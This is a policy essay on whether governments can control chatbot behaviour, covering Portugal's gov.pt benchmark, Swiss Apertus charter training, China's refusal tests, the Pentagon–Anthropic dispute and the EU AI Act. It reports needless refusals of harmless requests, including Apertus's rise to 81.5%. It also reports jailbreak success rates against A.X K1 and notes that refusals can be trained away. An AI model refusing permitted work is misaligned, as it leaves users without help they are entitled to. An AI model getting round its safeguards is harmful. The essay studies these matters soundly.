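*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival that the team built and runs on its own machines at the University of Lisbon. The rival uses Gervásio, a family of Llama models that the team had trained further on Portuguese. The program first searches the portal for pages whose titles relate to the user's question, and the model classifies the question as being about public services or not. If it is, the program supplies up to three relevant pages and the model answers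 from them. If not, the model generates a reply that it can't help, with a suggestion to reword the question.

Both chatbots, and several models that were given no documents, answered 146 questions. Each question had a direct version and a wordier one that described the user's situation. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how close it was to the right one. A separate test used 61 questions that a public chatbot should not answer, such as requests for a dirty joke or a diagnosis of depression.

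| System | Direct questions | Wordier questions | Unsuitable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with documents | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Gervásio 8B with documents | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |
| Gervásio 8B alone | 2.56 | 2.48 | 84% |

The larger local system matched the commercial one, but the smaller one did not. Even with documents, the smaller system did worse than a 70-billion-weight Llama without any. The researchers call their models small, but they are small only compared with the largest commercial ones.

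Supplying documents raised Gervásio 70B's score on direct questions by 0.61, while the extra Portuguese training had raised Llama's by 0.24. Branco and colleagues did not test the original Llama with documents. With them, it might also have come close to the commercial chatbot. If so, Portugal would have needed only its own copy of Llama, without the extra Portuguese training.

The differences at the top are too small to name a winner. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model Gervásio 70B was built on, and it may rate wording like its own more highly. The researchers also developed Gervásio and partnered with the agency responsible for gov.pt, although that agency is also responsible for the commercial chatbot.

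The local system rejected 6% of legitimate questions as off-topic. When 100 people used it at once on ten NVIDIA chips, 95% of them got the first 100 tokens, a short paragraph, within 30 seconds. With 500 users, 95% got them within 89 seconds. The researchers conclude that a government agency could easily afford the system, which seems plausible, but they do not give a cost.

### Why a narrow task is easier

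A person who asks gov.pt how to register a birth needs information that the government has already written down. The model only has to find the right page and restate it, so gaps in its knowledge matter much less than in an exam answered from memory. The designers can also make the system reject every question on another subject, which a general chatbot can't do. That step seems to account for much of the good behavior in the table. Even the weak 8-billion-weight model declined 97% of unsuitable questions as part of the full system, compared with 84% on its own.

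Those 61 questions were plain, however, and Branco and colleagues did not try any jailbreaks. A system that declines to tell a dirty joke might still comply with a request backed by a forged letter from a professor, so their refusal scores can't be compared with those of the other two audits.

The local system gives the Portuguese government little extra control over what the chatbot tells people about public services. Both chatbots draw on the portal's pages, so officials can correct either one's facts by editing a page. The local system's main advantage is that nobody else can update or withdraw the model, which helps the government preserve the chatbot's behavior.

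### Performance and control

All of these tests measure performance, and their results don't show whether a government controls the model. A model needs knowledge to explain what guests wear to a Korean wedding, or what South Korea and Japan each say about Dokdo. It agrees with Seoul on Dokdo if it gives Seoul's position as its own. The South Korean government's ability to change either answer depends on its power over the people who hold the weights, write the system message and train the next version.

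The exams in the audit by Chae and colleagues measured only knowledge. The ratings by native speakers are harder to interpret, because a rater could mark an answer down for getting a custom wrong or for approving of one the rater dislikes. In the cultural scenarios, a model passes by warning the user, whether or not it agrees with the law or custom involved. Some scenarios concern laws on blasphemy or on insulting a monarch, and a model can defend the law or call it unjust and still pass, so a government couldn't tell from the score whether its chatbot would defend such a law. Survey comparisons like those on the importance of God come closer to measuring agreement, and they too showed no clear advantage for home models.

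None of the tests measured how much control a government would have over the model. GPT-4o did best on the Korean exam, but the South Korean government could not have retrained it to correct its mistakes. Typhoon did worse in Thai than a foreign model of the same size, but its weights are public, so the Thai government could retrain it without anyone's permission. HyperCLOVA X falls between the two. Naver had not released the weights of the version in the exam, so a ministry using it would have depended on Naver much as it would have on OpenAI, although Naver is subject to Korean law.

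Neither audit tested control directly. To do that, researchers would have to choose a behavior, measure it, have the government ask for a change, and measure again, then repeat the measurement after the next update and under attack.

The jailbreak results are relevant to one part of control, because a user who gets around a model's refusals removes a behavior its developers wanted to keep. Nine out of ten attacks succeeded on A.X K1, so its refusals are not well protected. But this result applies to one version of the model, and whoever trains the next version can make the refusals harder to get around.

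SK Telecom made safety one of the aims of the later stages of training A.X K2, the successor to A.X K1. Choi and colleagues tested only A.X K1, so their results don't show whether A.X K2 resists attacks better. A poor score for A.X K1 doesn't mean that nobody in South Korea can change how the next model behaves. But SK Telecom trains these models, and a jailbreak test can't show whether the science ministry could order the company to change one.

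## Governments that set model behavior by charter, law or contract

Some public bodies have tried to control a model's behavior by writing rules and getting a developer to apply them. Swiss public institutions used a charter, China a law, the US Defense Department a contract, and the European Union a regulation that covers foreign suppliers. How much control each gained depends on who wrote the rule, how the developer applied it to the model, how anyone checked the result, and who could later change the rule.

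### The Swiss charter

Apertus comes closest to full public ownership. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it from scratch with the national supercomputing center and published the weights, code and training data. The technical report on the first version, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes a "Swiss AI Charter" of the values the universities wanted the model to have. The charter draws on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building.

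The charter is just over two pages long. Its 11 articles cover subjects such as preventing harm, resolving conflicts between values and supporting group decisions. Under Article 10, humans must keep ultimate control, and the model must not express interests of its own, including self-preservation.

The project's team wrote the charter, not a ministry or parliament. The team then recruited 163 Swiss residents and asked them how far a chatbot should follow each article. On average, 97.3% of those who took a side agreed, or 90.8% when neutral answers are included.

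Agreement was this high partly because the articles are so general. Few people object to accurate answers or courtesy, and the main question did not cover what a chatbot should do when two principles conflict. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, verified facts and sound reasoning came first, and collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognizably Swiss of the eleven, came near the bottom.

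### From the charter to the weights

For the first version of Apertus, released in September 2025, the team used the charter only on controversial topics. They gave the full text to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and had it rate possible answers from 1 to 9. Instead of taking the single most likely rating, they used the average

score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 9·P(9),

where P(k) is the probability that Qwen assigned to rating k. If Qwen gave 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 7, the score was 7.6. Apertus also wrote ten reference answers to each prompt. The reward for an answer was the share of those ten that scored no higher, so an answer that matched or beat eight of them earned 0.8. Training then made answers with high rewards more likely.

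A Chinese company's model thus interpreted the Swiss charter in thousands of cases. The team tested Qwen's ratings by having it score progressively worse answers, but Qwen had also produced those answers. The test shows that the ratings were consistent, not that Swiss readers would have agreed with them. Other Qwen models lean toward Beijing's position on Taiwan, so the ratings on that subject deserve a separate check. The team can at least replace Qwen as the judge in a later version, and anyone can read the instructions Qwen received.

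Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, has a separate training stage for the charter. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model answers a prompt, and a newer Qwen model compares the answer with the charter and writes a critique. The software calculates how likely each word of the answer would have been if the prompt had included that critique. The software then trains the model to produce those probabilities from the prompt alone.

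This stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours on 128 chips, or 256 chip-hours. Pretraining the first large Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours. A government that downloaded someone else's model would need little computing power to run the same stage with its own charter.

The team put performance ahead of the charter when the two conflicted. They also tried having Apertus criticize its own answers, which followed the charter better (a win rate of 73.2%, against 67.4% with Qwen) but lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so they chose Qwen. They dropped the stage from the larger model, with 70 billion weights, because early runs had damaged its mathematics. After the release, they traced the damage to a mismatch in how two training stages split text into tokens. Once they fixed the mismatch, the stage raised the larger model's charter score by 2.4%.

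That model did not necessarily ignore the charter. An earlier training stage, which did not use the charter, taught both models to be helpful and truthful and raised their charter scores by 22.5 and 21.3 points. The charter test therefore seems to measure mostly qualities that any developer would want in an assistant. Xu and colleagues report no separate result for the charter's specifically Swiss parts.

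### Side effects and copies

The training also made the models refuse far more requests, although the team had tried to avoid needless refusals. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% before the alignment stages to 81.5% after them, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of these requests arguably deserve a refusal, and most of the increase came before the charter stage.

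The smaller model still complied with 31.5% of jailbreaks written by people, but only 1.3% of plain harmful requests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against misuse is the model's limited ability, and that anyone can train the refusals away. Before the release, they removed the refusals and tested how dangerous the resulting models were, which was a sensible precaution because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

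Operators can also remove part of the charter without further training the model, by deleting lines from the recommended system message, which contains a summary of the charter. For example, they can delete the rule "Build consensus over winner-take-all outcomes", which appears in the version listed by LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5*, a page from the maker of a program for running models on a personal computer.

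By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times (Ibrahim 2026, *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*). The project knew of more than a hundred derivative versions (Swissinfo, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*). Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* reports that an upcoming version of Singapore's SEA-LION will also build on Apertus. Singapore would then inherit behavior that Swiss researchers chose, although it could read exactly what they intended.

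### Who should write a charter?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues planned to open the charter to wider public participation. A Danish team, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, has since proposed a way to do this in *Living constitutions* (2026). They argue that a national model needs a charter because frontier developers design their models for use everywhere, with no particular country's laws or democratic traditions in mind.

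Under the proposal, a deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement over it concerns values rather than facts, persists after informed discussion, and divides groups rather than individuals. For each contested provision, the charter would contain a main text and a minority text of equal standing. For example, if a country were split over adoption by same-sex couples, its charter would record both positions and who holds them. Developers could have the model present both, use the main text by default, or refer the question to a person.

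This would expose the political choice that survey averages hide, though someone would still have to make it. Anyone could see if the same group lost in every revision.

Beltoft and colleagues also simulated the process and found that the charter stayed stable even when half of the participating citizens acted in bad faith. They assumed, however, that people with good intentions held 75% of the seats in the deliberative body. The process may therefore offer some protection against trolls, but the simulation provides little evidence of what would happen if a government appointed its own supporters to the body. They also concede that whoever designs the process makes value-laden choices before any citizen has a say.

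### China's content rules

China's government influences model behavior without owning the companies that build the models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The list is too vague to train a model on, but the measures also contain more specific bans, including on content that incites the overthrow of state power or undermines national unity. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the problem (for instance by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities.

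Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, that turned the rules into tests:

| Type of question | Minimum in the test bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
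| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A national standard has since replaced the document. The questions in the last row, which models should answer, include ones about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by blocking every mention of politics. This may help explain why DeepSeek's R1 usually gave a stock statement on sensitive subjects instead of refusing.

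Of these cases, China has the most complete system for linking government rules to tests of the models. The censorship measured in Chinese models suggests that this system works but does not prove it, because those models also differ from foreign ones in other ways.

Liu and colleagues suggest that companies restrict their models' answers more than the state might want because they risk punishment for an answer that is too free, but much less for one that is too cautious. A broad refusal is therefore safer for them than a precise one. Chinese officials tolerate some criticism online because it alerts them to local problems, but a company that trains a model has no such use for it.

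This control also has limits. The strictest models in the study were not the hardest to get around by rewording a request. Z.ai works under the same law as DeepSeek, yet its GLM 5.2 wrote most of the posts critical of China that researchers requested. The law covers public services in China but not copies running abroad, so Perplexity could retrain R1 without the Chinese government's permission. Inside China, however, the authorities can block foreign services that break the rules, which leaves users few legal alternatives to the models that comply.

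### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

The United States has both the leading developers and the power to regulate them, but in early 2026 its Defense Department could not get Anthropic to accept its terms. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

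In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally determined that using Anthropic's model, Claude, in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

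Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk covered by the law. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further challenge.

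The ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude but does not require Anthropic to supply it on the Pentagon's terms. The dispute was also about permitted uses of the model, which are separate from how the model responds to requests. Even if Anthropic had dropped both prohibitions, Claude might have refused some of the department's requests because of its training.

In June, by contrast, Anthropic changed a filter within three weeks of the government's complaint. It had lost one large customer by refusing the Pentagon, while the June order had taken its newest models away from every customer. A government's influence over a supplier seems to depend more on what the government can take away than on where the company is based.

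*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a position paper by Grogan (2026), instead argues that a government that holds a model's weights does not depend on the supplier's policies, finances or staff. Holding the weights would have solved the Pentagon's problem with Anthropic's terms, but Pentagon engineers would still have had to remove the model's trained refusals. Grogan notes, however, that most of the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 were Chinese, so the Pentagon would have gained independence from Anthropic by adopting a model it had other reasons to distrust.

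### Localized versions of ChatGPT

If the Pentagon could not negotiate the terms it wanted, smaller governments are unlikely to do much better. Partners such as Estonia and the UAE can get local material added to ChatGPT, but OpenAI keeps the model weights and the final say over the model's rules.

Many of a partner's requests are easy for OpenAI to meet, and it may be quite accommodating on those. Estonian teachers, for example, probably care more about the curriculum than about who holds the model's weights. Requests that conflict with OpenAI's published rules are more difficult, and a request that the model reflect Seoul's position on Dokdo might be one of them.

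Outsiders often cannot tell what a government has asked for. Lu and colleagues mention a 12-month agreement between the Australian government and OpenAI for the "provision of AI", and note that such contracts often remain undisclosed. The Swiss charter is easier for the public to access than the terms of the Australian agreement.

### What the EU can demand of foreign suppliers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of open models are exempt from some documentation duties.

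The most powerful models carry additional duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test it, including with attacks, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 · N · T,

where N is the number of weights and T the number of training tokens. For the first large Apertus model this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold.

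In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

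The Act lets the EU check foreign models more closely than most buyers can, but gives it much less power over what they answer. "Systemic risk" includes serious harm to public safety or fundamental rights, so the Commission could probably act against a model that readily helped people make weapons. It could hardly demand that a model change its answer about a border. The power belongs to the Commission, so a Danish or Polish ministry would have to persuade it to act.

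Disclosure also has limits. The Apertus team followed the EU's template for its training-data summary, although Switzerland is outside the EU. *Apertus v1.5*, an assessment by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, gave the summary a C for transparency, partly for not explaining how the project had used web crawlers. Outsiders can find out much more from Apertus's actual training data, which is published, but for a model whose data are secret, they might have only a summary of similar quality.

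The rules also do not cover most national fine-tunes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a program that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning that weakened refusals in experiments used far less than that. Other parts of the Act may apply to the finished service, but the duties on general-purpose models would not require the program to test whether its changes had made the model less safe.

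### Regulation compared with ownership

| Case | Who wrote the rule | How it entered the model | Who checks | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Project team | Training with AI judges; system message | Project team and outside researchers | Project team; anyone, in their own copy |
| Chinese services | State, in general terms | Developers' training and filters | Developers and regulators | State and developers; anyone abroad with the weights |
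| Pentagon and Anthropic | Anthropic; the Pentagon demanded its own terms | Contract terms, separate from training | The two parties, then the courts | Neither party alone |
| Localized ChatGPT | OpenAI, with requests from the partner | Local material added to the global model | Partner, by asking questions | OpenAI |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | Developers' testing and risk reduction | Developers and the Commission | EU lawmakers; developers choose the methods |

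The table supports the objection that a government can influence chatbots more by regulating suppliers than by building a sovereign model. China's government owns none of the private companies in the second row, yet it has probably influenced its citizens' chatbots more than Switzerland's public institutions have influenced the ones Swiss people use. A rule for suppliers covers the models people already use, whereas a national model affects only those who switch to it. In South Korea, where about nine in ten users of AI apps use ChatGPT, a rule that OpenAI obeyed would reach far more people than even a perfect Korean model. Regulation also costs much less than pretraining a model.

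How far this works depends on the supplier's incentives. Let c be what it costs a supplier to comply with a rule, v the value of the country's market to it, F the fine, and p the chance that the regulator catches a violation. Ignoring its reputation, the supplier does best by complying only if

c < v and c < p·F.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion has a 25% chance of paying the EU's maximum fine of €1.2 billion if it breaks a rule. The expected fine is €300 million, so the company would do better to comply at a cost of €100 million, provided that the European market is worth more to it than that cost. If a country whose market is worth €20 million passed the same law, the company would leave. Small countries therefore gain a lot from regulating together, as EU members do.

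For a company like Anthropic, c also includes any damage to the principles it wants to be known for, which may be why it gave up the Pentagon contract. When a government demands a change to how a model answers political questions, the supplier also has to consider how customers in other countries would react.

Advocates of ownership reply that regulation stops working when a supplier leaves or its home government orders it out. The European Commission can order a model off the European market but cannot make a supplier keep it there. When the US government cut off Fable in June 2026, the Commission could only object, and the AI Act would not have changed that even if its enforcement powers had been in force. China avoids this problem because it regulates domestic developers that are good enough to replace foreign ones, which few other countries have.

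The reply is more convincing about access than about day-to-day behavior. A fallback copy of an open-weight model protects a government against a supplier's withdrawal at a fraction of the cost of building a model from scratch. A ministry can also influence some behavior through procurement, by requiring a supplier to pass the ministry's own test questions before every update and withholding payment if it fails. Procurement cannot stop a supplier from leaving, but a model's owner can also lose the engineers who maintain it. The Apertus team owned the weights, data and code, which gave it every technical means of setting values, but it still released its largest model without the charter stage because of a configuration error it found too late.

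### Control over citizens

A government that can reliably set, check and maintain a model's behavior can also use the model against its own citizens. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025), the legal scholar Frazier makes a more general case, arguing that treating AI as a national security asset concentrates it in state-backed institutions and diverts money from uses such as health care to ones that strengthen the state. The essay is mainly about military competition, not chatbots, and some sovereign programs, including Apertus, publish far more than commercial developers do. Still, centralization is a reasonable worry when one ministry funds the model, approves its charter and runs the service.

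The Chinese evidence makes the danger more concrete. Liu and colleagues observe that when a censor deletes a post, others may notice and count the gap, but only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. A model can also withhold help with ordinary work, such as drafting a petition or translating a leaflet. A person who receives a bland answer may not realize that the government influenced it.

A democratic government could do something similar on a smaller scale. Before an election, a ministry could change its chatbot's system message to make answers about a failed policy more flattering, without retraining the model or telling anyone. Better technical control would only make the change more reliable.

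In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans limited what the government could do with Claude. A department with its own model weights would have had no supplier contract to restrict it. There is a good case that elected officials and courts, not a company, should decide how a military uses lawful tools, and a contract allowing "any lawful use" still leaves the law in place. But surveillance laws often lag behind technology, and Anthropic's refusal at least made the disagreement public.

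Law can restrain governments as well as suppliers. The AI Act bans some uses by public authorities, such as social scoring, and restricts police use of live facial recognition. But it exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, the areas where several governments most want control.

Frazier proposes publicly funded AI institutions with independence like that of central banks. A fixed share of military AI budgets would pay for part of their work. Such an institution could hold a national model's weights and publish the model's charter and system message, along with every change to either. Citizens could then compare the published rules with the model's answers. The government would give up some control over the model, including the ability to change it without telling the public.
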